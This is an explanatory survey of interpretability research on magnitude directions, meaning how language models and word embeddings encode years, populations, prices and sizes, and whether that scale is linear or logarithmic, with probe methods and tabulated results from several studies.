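# Magnitude directions in language models: how years, populations, prices and sizes are encoded, and whether the scale is logarithmic

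## What a magnitude direction is and how researchers look for one

A magnitude direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which some quantity rises or falls. The quantity may be a person's year of birth, a city's population, a price, or the size of a number in the text. Researchers can often recover such quantities from the activations with just a weighted sum, even though the model learned to predict text and nobody built a number line or a calendar into it. They disagree about whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, with the step from 10 to 100 as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. How much models rely on these directions when they produce an answer is also unsettled.

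Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can run and inspect, and mostly from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, could ask OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questions about numbers but could not access its activations, so it remains unknown whether models like GPT-4.1 represent numbers in the same way.

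### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Different models split the same text differently. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used 26 test numbers between 1 and 1,000; Llama 3 kept 25 of them as single tokens, while Mistral split all 26. A model then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers in each vector and 32 layers.

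Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this computation in terms of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and its feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the stream:

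$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l$$

A token's hidden state, or activation, at layer $l$ is its vector $h_l$ after that layer. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so one layer can record a quantity by adding more or less of a fixed vector, and a later layer can recover it with a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. The linear representation hypothesis, which motivates much of the research on magnitude, is that models store many concepts this way.

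A quantity can get into a hidden state in two ways, which are easily confused. The text may state it as a numeral, as in "The treaty dates from 1985", so that the model only has to convert digits into a size. Or the model may recall it from training. The question "In what year was Karl Popper born?" contains no number, so if the hidden state at "Popper" encodes the year 1902, the model has recalled that year from what it learned in training.

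Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, study numerals by giving models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and taking the hidden state at a number's last digit. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, study names of places, people and works, and take the hidden state at the last token of the name. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, do the same but place the name inside a question like the one about Popper. Gurnee and Tegmark try to predict the true date or location, while Heinzerling and Inui try to predict whatever answer the model gives. If a model misdates a philosopher, the error therefore lowers the score in Gurnee and Tegmark's study but not necessarily in Heinzerling and Inui's.

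### Linear probes and their scores

Researchers usually look for a magnitude direction with a linear probe, a linear regression or classifier trained to predict a quantity from hidden states. Probes became popular through research on grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tested whether a layer's activations encoded syntactic categories or sentence length.

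To build a probe for years of death, Gurnee and Tegmark run each name through the model and stack the hidden states from one layer into a matrix $H$, with a row for each person and a column for each dimension. A vector $y$ holds the known years. Ridge regression then chooses the weights $w$:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \; \|y - Hw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$$

The first term grows with the prediction errors and the second with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a new hidden state $h$, the predicted year is the weighted sum $h \cdot \hat{w}$, usually plus a constant. The candidate magnitude direction is $\hat{w}$ scaled to length one. Moving $h$ along this direction raises the prediction fastest, and moving it at right angles leaves the prediction unchanged. Researchers normally repeat the fit at every layer.

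Researchers penalize large weights because hidden states have so many dimensions. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit. It fitted them perfectly at every layer, so the quality of the fit could not be used to choose a layer. Gurnee and Tegmark used datasets of about 20,000 to 40,000 names each, tuned $\lambda$ by cross-validation (repeated fits, each scored on examples left out of it), and reported scores only for names outside the training set.

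Researchers keep the probe linear, even though a larger network might predict better, because a numeral's value is already present in its digits and a flexible enough decoder could compute it from almost any hidden state. Heinzerling and Inui therefore measure how easily the value can be extracted. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual worry that complex probes may infer features the language model itself does not use.

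A linear probe can mislead too. Gurnee and Tegmark imagine a model that stores only which country a place is in. A probe could weight each country's feature by that country's latitude and predict latitudes quite well even though the model had no map, because the probe would have learned the geometry from its training labels.

Two scores recur in this research. The coefficient of determination compares a probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean:

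$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Because the denominator is the spread of the true values, $R^2$ depends on the dataset as well as the probe. A probe with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 20 years scores above 0.99 on dates spread evenly over 3,000 years, but only about 0.52 on dates spread evenly over a single century. With raw populations or prices, a few huge values can dominate the sum, so errors on small values hardly count.

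The Spearman correlation works on ranks. It replaces every value and every prediction by its place in the sorted order and computes an ordinary correlation between the two lists:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R(y), R(\hat{y}))}{\sigma(R(y))\,\sigma(R(\hat{y}))}$$

where $R$ stands for the ranks and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1. Any stretching or squeezing of the scale that keeps the order leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so a high value is good evidence of ordering and no evidence at all about spacing.

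### Principal components and partial least squares

A probe answers to its labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses none: it looks for the directions in which hidden states vary most. Partial least squares (PLS) stands closer to the probe and looks for directions that vary together with a given quantity. With centred data and $w$ restricted to length one, the first direction of each solves

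$$\text{PCA: } \max_w \mathrm{Var}(Hw) \qquad\qquad \text{PLS: } \max_w \mathrm{Cov}(Hw, y)$$

Both methods can go on to extract further directions.

PCA can miss a quantity that the model encodes clearly if something else varies more. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several components separated types of entity, and a probe needed more than a few components to predict well. Heinzerling and Inui chose PLS for this reason, and it predicted well from far fewer dimensions. They use "direction" for subspaces of several dimensions as well as for single lines.

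The labels that help PLS find a quantity also affect the spacing between values in its projection. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) applied PLS and PCA to the same kind of number prompts and saw much stronger compression of large numbers with PCA. They attribute the difference to PLS favouring agreement with the target over the original distances between points, which is plausible because their PLS targets were the raw numbers. PCA can also mislead, because the direction of greatest variance may follow something correlated with size, such as the number of digits, rather than size itself.

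### Linear, monotone and log-compressed scales

Let $p(q)$ be the position of quantity $q$ along a direction. On a linear scale, $p(q) = a + bq$, so equal differences in quantity correspond to equal distances along the direction. On a log-compressed scale, $p(q)$ is close to $a + b\log q$, so the distance between two quantities depends on their ratio: $p(q_2) - p(q_1) \approx b\log(q_2/q_1)$. A monotone scale is any scale that preserves the order of the quantities, including linear and log-compressed scales.

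Heinzerling and Inui define monotone representation for entities with a numeric property. Take three entities with quantities $q_h > q_i > q_j$ and hidden states $x_h, x_i, x_j$. The representation is monotone if there is a single vector $u$ such that

$$x_h - x_j = \alpha_{hj}u, \qquad x_i - x_j = \alpha_{ij}u, \qquad \alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij} > 0$$

for every such triple. In words, one gets from the smallest quantity to either of the others by moving along $u$, and the larger quantity lies further out. Read strictly, this puts all the hidden states on one line, which cannot hold for real names: Karl Popper and the actress Nina Foch differ in a great deal besides year of birth. Heinzerling and Inui use the definition as an ideal. They add varying amounts of a direction to a hidden state and check whether the year that the model states moves steadily with the amount.

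In a toy example of how the scores behave, the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit along one direction at their base-10 logarithms, and a fitted straight line predicts each number from its position.

| Number | Position | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −185 |
| 10 | 1 | 123 |
| 100 | 2 | 432 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 741 |

The points are in perfect order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. Each tenfold increase covers the same distance, although the gaps between the numbers are 9, 90 and 900. The straight line fits badly, giving a negative value for 1 and a value about twelve times too large for 10. Its $R^2$ is still 0.68, which could look fair to someone who didn't check the individual predictions. Fitting the same points to the logarithms of the numbers raises $R^2$ to 1.

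Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which makes the form of the scale harder to determine. For example, the four numbers could have a second coordinate, at right angles to the first, equal to the number divided by 1,000. A probe for logarithms could then score 1 from the first coordinate alone, and a probe for raw values could score 1 from the second. PCA would return a direction fairly close to the logarithmic coordinate, because the points spread further along it. If the second coordinate were ten times larger, PCA would instead return something close to the raw scale. A single successful probe therefore shows that its target can be read from the hidden states, but doesn't rule out another scale in the model.

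An encoding can be "linear" in the sense these papers use and still be log-compressed. In the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, the word means that a linear probe can read the value, and they had their probes predict $\log_2$ of the number for numerical stability. Heinzerling and Inui's "linear representation" also refers to where the information lies, not how the values are spaced.

The range of the data matters as much. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that a logarithm is nearly straight over a short interval, which might explain why earlier studies saw linear scales. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the stretch from 1900 to 1950 is less than 3% longer than the stretch from 1950 to 2000, a difference too small to detect through the noise in any real probe. Birth years from one century therefore give researchers almost no evidence about which scale a model has, but populations or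 numerals that span several powers of ten can.

### Form and use

Two questions run through the evidence: what form the scale takes, and whether the model uses what a probe can read.

To study the form of the scale, researchers compare probes with different targets, or examine the spacing of points along PCA and PLS directions. They also test a probe on kinds of entity or notation that it was not trained on, since a direction that also works on these is less likely to be a product of one dataset. Representational similarity analysis uses the distances between all pairs of hidden states (325 pairs for Cacioli's 26 numbers) instead of looking for a direction. It checks whether these distances rank in the same order as the differences between the numbers or the differences between their logarithms. The result describes the overall arrangement of the hidden states, and Cacioli notes that any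 smooth, order-preserving compression would produce similar correlations. Hidden states for numbers may also contain periodic features, which repeat at a fixed interval, such as every 10, and do not line up by size along any one direction.

Finding information in a model with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, because networks can encode information their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on synthetic data and could read a property from them well above chance even when that property was random noise. Yuchi and colleagues list the same limitation for their own number probes.

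To test whether a model uses a magnitude direction, researchers therefore have to examine its output. Behavioural tests measure how well the model compares quantities, sometimes by its Weber fraction, the relative difference it needs to tell two magnitudes apart reliably. Good answers do not show which internal feature produced them, so researchers also intervene on the model's hidden states. Steering replaces a hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the magnitude direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, to see whether the stated quantity changes. Random directions of the same length serve as a control. Activation patching usually replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a different prompt.

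A successful push shows that the direction can change the model's answer, but not that the model normally depends on that direction. A failed push is inconclusive too, because the model may read the quantity from several directions together or in a nonlinear way. How a model represents a quantity can also differ from how it uses it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes numbers that lie along a curve in activation space, while the model compares two numbers using a single straight direction.

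## Tests on word embeddings before large language models

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. "Crane" therefore has the same vector in a text about birds as in one about building sites. Between 2015 and 2022, several groups looked for quantities in these embeddings and in the first language models that followed them. They usually found a rough order, but few of their tests could show how the quantities were spaced.

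### Countries and cities

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, asked whether word vectors contain the hard facts that a knowledge base lists, such as a country's population. They took vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities from word2vec, a widely used embedding method, and the true values from the public database FreeBase. For each numeric attribute they rescaled the values linearly to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a logistic regression to 60% of the entities:

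$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the entity's word vector and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted value. The prediction always rises with the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, so $w$ is a magnitude direction in the sense used for language models.

They then scored only the order of the predictions. In their example, Germany has 80 million inhabitants, Spain 36 million and the Netherlands 17 million. A prediction of 56 million for Spain counts as correct because Spain stays in second place, but a prediction of 16 million counts as an error because it moves Spain to third. The score for an attribute is the median number of places by which the predictions miss, divided by the length of the list. Averaged over 707 numeric attributes of countries, the word vectors scored 0.22, where 0 is perfect and guessing the mean every time scores 0.35. For cities, the figures were 0.25 and 0.35.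 The word vectors did fairly well, since even a regression given the FreeBase values as input reached only 0.14 for countries and 0.21 for cities.

The results varied a lot between attributes. Latitude and longitude scored 0.07, GDP per head 0.11, total GDP 0.22 and population 0.25. Gupta and colleagues explain the better score for GDP per head by what people write about. Texts mention that Luxembourg is rich, whereas total GDP is a poor guide to life in a country. Founding dates did worse than guessing the mean, though only 61 countries had one. International calling codes did well at 0.12, even though they don't measure anything about a country. Codes beginning with 2 belong to Africa and codes beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe, so the regression could rank them just by locating the countries. The same could be true of other attributes that vary by region.

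This design does not measure the spacing between values. A ranking records only their order, and the regression makes the scale nonlinear. China and India set the top of the population range, so most countries lie close to 0 after the rescaling, where the formula gives $\hat{y} \approx e^{w \cdot x + b}$. For small countries, the weighted sum therefore behaves like the logarithm of the population, however the word vectors are arranged.

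### Numerals as words

Common numerals, like other common words, have their own vectors in word embeddings. In 2019, two groups tested whether the vector for "75" reflects its value. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), which studies numeracy in newer models that turn whole sentences into vectors, traces interest in the subject to that year.

In *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019) checked, without training a probe, whether numbers close in value have vectors close in direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. In the easiest type of test, the vector for 3 must be closer to the vector for 4 than to the one for 1,000,000. In a harder type, it must be closer to 4 than to 5, and in the hardest, closer to 4 than to any other number. They ran 2,260 tests of each type on ready-made vectors from word2vec's skip-gram method, GloVe (which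 learns from counts of how often words occur together) and FastText (which adds fragments of words).

The embeddings passed 82 to 96% of the easiest tests, but only 52 to 63% of those that compared the closest number with the second closest, where guessing would pass half. On the hardest test they passed 3 to 18%, which is poor for exact values but far above the 0.04% for random vectors. When Naik and colleagues retrained the embeddings and tested 31,860 numbers, scores on the two harder tests fell to about chance, while scores on the easiest stayed between 73 and 98%. The embeddings also mostly failed to match numerals with their words, such as "3" with "three".

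To explain the pattern, Naik and colleagues looked at the words that follow numbers in a million sentences. Months and "percent" follow small numbers, "census" and "election" follow numbers that may be years, and "ZIP" or "block" follow larger ones. Vectors learned from such contexts can separate days of the month from postcodes without encoding a scale of size. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a similar case, a hypothetical model that stores only countries but still lets a probe predict latitudes.

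However, cosine similarity is a strict test of a magnitude direction because it compares whole vectors. The result depends on everything the vectors encode as well as magnitude, including the periodic patterns that researchers later found in classical embeddings. Numbers could be well ordered along one direction and still have the wrong neighbours in the full space. When Naik and colleagues instead predicted each number's value from its nearest neighbours, $R^2$ ranged from 0.41 to 0.83.

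### Probes for numerical value

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, started from NAQANet, a model that answered questions about numbers surprisingly well. It was then the best system on a reading test with many numerical questions, and it scored 49 out of 100 overall but 89 on either-or comparisons such as "Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay?" The model had no special component for numerical size, so the information had to come from its word and character vectors.

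Wallace and colleagues tested whether word embeddings encode magnitude by training probes on three tasks: picking the largest of five numbers, decoding a number's value, and adding two numbers. For the first task, they used numbers close together because widely spaced ones would be too easy. For each range of integers, they trained the probes on 80% and tested them on the rest.

They compared word2vec and GloVe with ELMo and BERT, two early language models that compute a word's vector from its sentence. ELMo builds words from characters. BERT splits words into pieces, so it may split two numbers of similar value in different places. They also tested small networks that read a numeral character by character, some trained on the tasks and some with their random initial weights. In the results below, the first two columns give the share of correct answers and the others give root-mean-square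 errors.

| Vectors | Largest of five, 0–99 | Largest of five, 0–9,999 | Decoding, 0–99 | Decoding, 0–999 | Decoding, 0–9,999 | Adding, 0–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.16 | 0.21 | 29.9 | 292.9 | 2,882.6 | 4,389.4 |
| word2vec | 0.90 | 0.71 | 2.3 | 18.8 | 333.5 | 210.1 |
| GloVe | 0.90 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 13.8 | 174.2 | 180.3 |
| ELMo | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.4 | 13.5 | 62.2 | 45.7 |
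| BERT | 0.95 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 29.0 | 431.8 | 454.8 |
| Untrained character network | 0.97 | 0.84 | 2.6 | 9.7 | 44.4 | 69.1 |
| Trained character network | 0.97 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 15.1 |

The decoding errors grow in large part because the ranges get wider. GloVe's typical error stays near 2% of the range, and BERT's stays between 3 and 4%. BERT's error of 432 on the widest range corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.98, yet a probe with that error cannot reliably distinguish 300 from 500.

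The untrained character network had learned nothing about numbers or language, yet on the widest range the probe decoded numbers more accurately from it than from any pretrained embedding. Its random weights preserve enough information about the digits for the probe to work out the value. ELMo reads characters in a similar way, so its good scores may owe as much to its architecture as to its training. Word2vec and GloVe are better evidence of learning because they treat each numeral as a whole word and don't see its digits, so they could only have learned from the surrounding text that 71 is close to 72.

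The decoding errors in the table come from a probe with three layers. Wallace and colleagues also tried linear regression, which did almost as well on small ranges and worse on large ones. For numbers from 0 to 999, the linear probe's error was 23 with GloVe and 64 with BERT, compared with 14 and 29 for the three-layer probe. This gap could reflect a compressed scale, which a straight line fits badly. The vectors must contain more than a logarithmic coordinate, though, because that alone would give a linear probe a typical error of about 140 on these numbers, much higher than the error with either embedding. The study does not show what else they contain, since its probes predicted only raw values and it did not compare them with logarithms.

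Wallace and colleagues used logarithms in one control, where they replaced the embedding with the number's value. The probes trained badly on large ranges of raw values, and the base-10 logarithm worked better. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the raw values were too large or too widely spread for the networks. The result shows which inputs suit a small network in training, but it is not evidence about the scale inside GloVe or BERT.

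### Failure beyond the training range

All of these scores come from numbers within the range of the training data. Wallace and colleagues also trained probes on integers between −500 and 500 and tested them on numbers between −2,000 and 2,000. Predictions outside the training range failed in a different way for each embedding. With BERT they mostly stayed near the highest training value, while with word2vec they fell as the true number rose.

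The probes showed the same weakness, though less severely, when picking the largest of five numbers. They were trained on numbers from 0 to 150 and tested on lists drawn from 151 to 200. Word2vec, GloVe and BERT scored between 0.11 and 0.21, no better than guessing. ELMo scored 0.38, and the best character network, which was trained on the task, scored 0.82.

If the embeddings placed numbers on a single, evenly spaced line, a linear probe fitted to part of that line should also work beyond its training range. The probes' failure to do so is evidence against such a line, but not conclusive evidence. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research showing that neural networks generally predict poorly outside their training range, so the probes may be partly at fault. The vectors for larger numerals may also differ in ways unrelated to size, for instance because 1950 appears in text mostly as a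 year.

NAQANet had the same problem. When Wallace and colleagues added at most 20 to the numbers in each passage, its score on questions about the longest or shortest item fell from 68 to 64. When they multiplied the numbers by a factor between 11 and 100, it fell to 32. They made these changes by swapping the numerals' vectors inside the model. This intervention replaces a numeral's whole vector, so it cannot show whether the model relies on a size direction or on some other feature of the numeral. A static embedding produces no answers on its own, so testing whether the size information is used requires a model like NAQANet built on top of it. Training NAQANet on extra passages with larger numbers roughly doubled its score on longest-or-shortest questions in a test set with even larger numbers.

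### Mass, length and price

In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to predict quantities such as an object's mass or price from word2vec, ELMo and BERT embeddings. The objects' names, such as "mouse" and "wedding ring", contain no digits from which a probe could compute the answer. The data came from measurements found near nouns on the web, which gave each object a spread of values instead of a single one. The researchers sorted these values into 12 buckets, one for each power of ten. For ELMo and BERT, they put the object's name in a short sentence such as "The X is heavy."

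One probe predicted how an object's values were distributed over the buckets. For mass, its most likely bucket was correct 26% of the time with word2vec, 33% with BERT and 36% with ELMo. A baseline that predicted the average distribution for every object scored 15%, and Zhang and colleagues put a loose upper limit at 54%. They conclude that the representations contain significant information about scale but fall well short of common sense. They also report higher accuracy on animals alone, where "crane" can only mean the bird. ELMo's score rose to 43%, but the baseline rose to 30%, so ELMo's lead shrank from 21 points to 13.

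The bucket probe treats its 12 buckets as unrelated classes, so it does not test for a single direction. A second probe tests for one by fitting an ordinary regression to the logarithm of each object's median value. It did no better than the baseline at picking the right bucket for lengths and prices. On a separate set of human comparisons, such as whether a person is bigger than a fox, the same regression was right 74% of the time with word2vec and 71% with BERT. Using the web measurements directly gave 77%. A single direction therefore ranked objects nearly as accurately as the training data allowed, but it predicted their absolute values much less well. Zhang and colleagues chose the logarithmic targets before training any probe, so their results are not evidence that the scale in the embeddings is logarithmic.

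Zhang and colleagues also tested where the knowledge of scale might come from. They retrained BERT on text with every number in a form of scientific notation, so that 314.1 became the digits 3141 with the exponent 2. The new model picked the right bucket slightly less often than BERT for most attributes, but its wrong answers tended to be closer to the right bucket. It did best on the human comparisons, at 76%, and on a set of product prices. They take this as a sign that models learn the scale of objects from the numbers that occur near their names. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one retrained model with mixed scores.

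Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, did without a trained probe. They built a size direction in GloVe from adjectives alone, by subtracting the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from those for "large", "big" and "huge" and averaging the nine differences. The position of an animal is then the inner product of its word vector with this direction:

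$$s(\text{horse}) = x_{\text{horse}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{9}\sum_{i,j}\left(x_{\text{large}_i} - x_{\text{small}_j}\right)$$

No size labels enter the calculation, so the direction cannot have picked up its order from them, as a probe's might.

They built similar lines for 16 other features, such as danger and wealth, and compared the positions with ratings from 25 people for each of 52 pairings of a category and a feature. The median correlation was 0.47. For the median pairing, the line put 65% of item pairs in the same order as the raters, compared with 50% expected by chance. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities. The ratings were highly reliable, so disagreement among the raters explains little of the mismatch between the lines and the ratings. When only the words for one end of the line were used, the median correlation fell to 0.06.

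*Semantic projection* (2018), a preprint by Grand, Blank and colleagues and an earlier version of the study, found that projections onto a size direction matched human ratings for animals and for mythological creatures. The preprint also tests whether a few extremes, such as whales and mice, produce the correlations. Among the 31 pairings with significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.62 to 0.50, roughly in line with the drop in agreement among the raters. However, the individual lines between opposite adjectives differed considerably in direction, with an average angle of 57 degrees between each line and the mean of the other eight. "Small to large" is therefore a set of loosely aligned directions whose average depends on the adjectives chosen.

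The ratings also limit what the comparison can show about spacing. People placed each item on a slider from 0 to 100, one category at a time. A blue whale has millions of times the mass of a mouse, but both had to fit on the same slider, so even a perfect correlation would only have shown that the embedding's spacing matched how people used the slider.

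## Reading dates, places and populations from names

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark extended the word-embedding studies to large language models, using six datasets far larger than the earlier lists of countries and cities.

### Six datasets of names

Three of the datasets contain places. The world set comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and covers cities, structures, and natural features such as lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, because a model may never have learned where they are. The United States set adds counties, postcodes and colleges. The New York set comes from the city government's list of mostly obscure schools, churches, stations and housing projects.

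The other three contain dates. One has the 350 most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Another has songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, with the creator's name added because many titles are generic ("Stephen King's It"). Each creator's works were all placed in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not date one King novel by having trained on others. The last has *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. Headlines are not names, and their wording can reveal the date. For example, a headline about "socially distanced" pilgrims in Mecca is unlikely to predate 2020.

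Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the models with no question attached and fitted a ridge probe to the hidden state at the name's last token. The targets were the raw coordinates or dates. Logarithms would be undefined for southern latitudes or years BC written as negative numbers. The results below are for the Llama 2 models, 60% of the way through the layers, on names outside the probe's training set. The last column gives results for a neural network with 256 hidden units instead of the linear probe.

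| Dataset | Entries | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | R², 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
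| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The datasets differ in range, so their $R^2$ scores are not comparable. If the headlines were spread evenly over ten years, an $R^2$ of 0.746 would mean a typical error of about a year and a half. The historical figures have a higher $R^2$, but their dates cover three thousand years and the errors are far larger. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test with the 7-billion-parameter model, and half of the predicted years of death were off by more than 95 years.

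On every dataset, larger models did better. The gain was greatest for New York and the headlines, where the smaller models had the most room to improve. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested Pythia, a family of models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which scored well below Llama 2. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less data, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2.

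### From tokens to entities

In every dataset, accuracy rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, as one would expect if the early layers have to work out which person or place a string of tokens refers to. Barenholtz found that before the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the vector of a name's last token predicted year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.31, and averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens raised this to 0.52. By layer 24 of 32, the figure was 0.78. So a good part of the information is already in the pieces of the name (a surname may suggest a country or an era), but the layers add a lot.

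The model recalls a date or location from a name without being asked for it. Gurnee and Tegmark put prompts such as "What was the release date of" before the name and found little or no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores markedly, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to each headline and probing there instead. The model may store a summary of a sentence at its full stop.

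### Linear probes and principal components

The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02 in any of the three Llama 2 models, and on headlines in the smallest model it did worse by almost 0.1. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode both. The weaker claim is safer, because with thousands of dimensions a linear probe can often combine several curved or uneven coordinates into a straight scale, and a nonlinear probe then does no better.

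Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the $k$ largest principal components, raising $k$ step by step. The Spearman correlation rose much faster than $R^2$, so a few components were enough to put names roughly in order, but predicting actual dates and coordinates took many more. They conclude that the models have their own coordinate system, prominent enough to appear in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs its other parameters to convert this system to degrees or years.

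A few components may hold dates in the right order but with uneven spacing, as in the toy example of numbers placed at their logarithms. The timeline could be stretched in some periods and squeezed in others, and further components would let the probe correct the spacing.

Part of the gap between the Spearman correlation and $R^2$ has causes other than a distorted scale. $R^2$ is squared, so if a probe's only errors are random, a correlation of 0.8 goes with an $R^2$ of 0.64. The dates are also unevenly spread. About a fifth of the historical figures died in the roughly two thousand years before 1150, and the rest in the nine centuries since. Errors on the ancient figures can lower $R^2$ a lot while barely changing the overall ranking. The faster rise of the Spearman correlation is therefore consistent with a distorted scale but doesn't prove that there is one.

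### Countries and centuries

A probe could reach a high $R^2$ on these datasets just by sorting people into centuries and places into countries. Barenholtz calculated that knowing each person's century would give an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, and knowing each place's country 0.96 for latitude. To test whether the probes do more than this, he subtracted the group averages from both the predictions and the true values and correlated what remained. He did the same with averaged static word vectors from GloVe and word2vec. The correlations were low for every representation, and he concluded that the language models' advantage comes mostly from coarse sorting, which word associations could also support.

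How low they should be depends on the probe's errors, which can easily swamp differences inside a century. Suppose a probe reads a genuine but noisy scale, with errors of the same size everywhere. If a share $s$ of the variance in the true values lies within groups, the correlation within groups should be about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{sR^2}{sR^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

Barenholtz's figures give an $s$ of 0.004 for centuries and 0.04 for latitude within countries. The "expected" columns below show the formula's results for his $R^2$ values, and the "found" columns show his measurements.

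| Vectors | Year of death, R² | Within centuries, found | Expected | Latitude, R² | Within countries, found | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The correlations for dates are almost exactly what a noisy timeline would produce, so their low values are not evidence against one. The correlations for latitude are lower than expected, which better fits Barenholtz's interpretation that the probe places a town mostly by its country. However, the hidden states contain more information about location than this probe uses. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The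 new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

Barenholtz's other comparison, which is harder to answer, used fixed vectors that a separate method, Wikipedia2Vec, had learned for individual Wikipedia articles rather than for words. For names that have such a vector, the vectors predicted year of death about as well as Llama-2-7B, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 against 0.82. On coordinates they reached 0.79, while the language model reached 0.89 and 0.90. The comparison favours the fixed vectors in two ways. They come from Wikipedia, the source of much of the data, and they already belong to the right person or place, which a language model has to identify from the name. Still, they involve no processing of context. A probe could therefore predict dates accurately using only associations between a person and the vocabulary of an era, so tests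 on countries or centuries left out of training are more informative.

### Reading the model's own answers

Heinzerling and Inui chose six properties that are common in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each property, they drew 1,000 entities at random from the most popular tenth, as judged by links in Wikidata and the length of the Wikipedia article. They asked the model a question about each entity, such as "How high is Sondrio?", and recorded the number in its answer as the target, whether or not it was correct. They then used the PLS regression to predict this number from the hidden state at the end of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They report no logarithms or other rescaling of the numbers, even for population.

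The table gives the best $R^2$ for four models. For Llama 2 13B, it also gives the number of PLS components needed to reach the best score and 95% of that score.

| Property | Llama 2 13B | Components for best R² | Components for 95% | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
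| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
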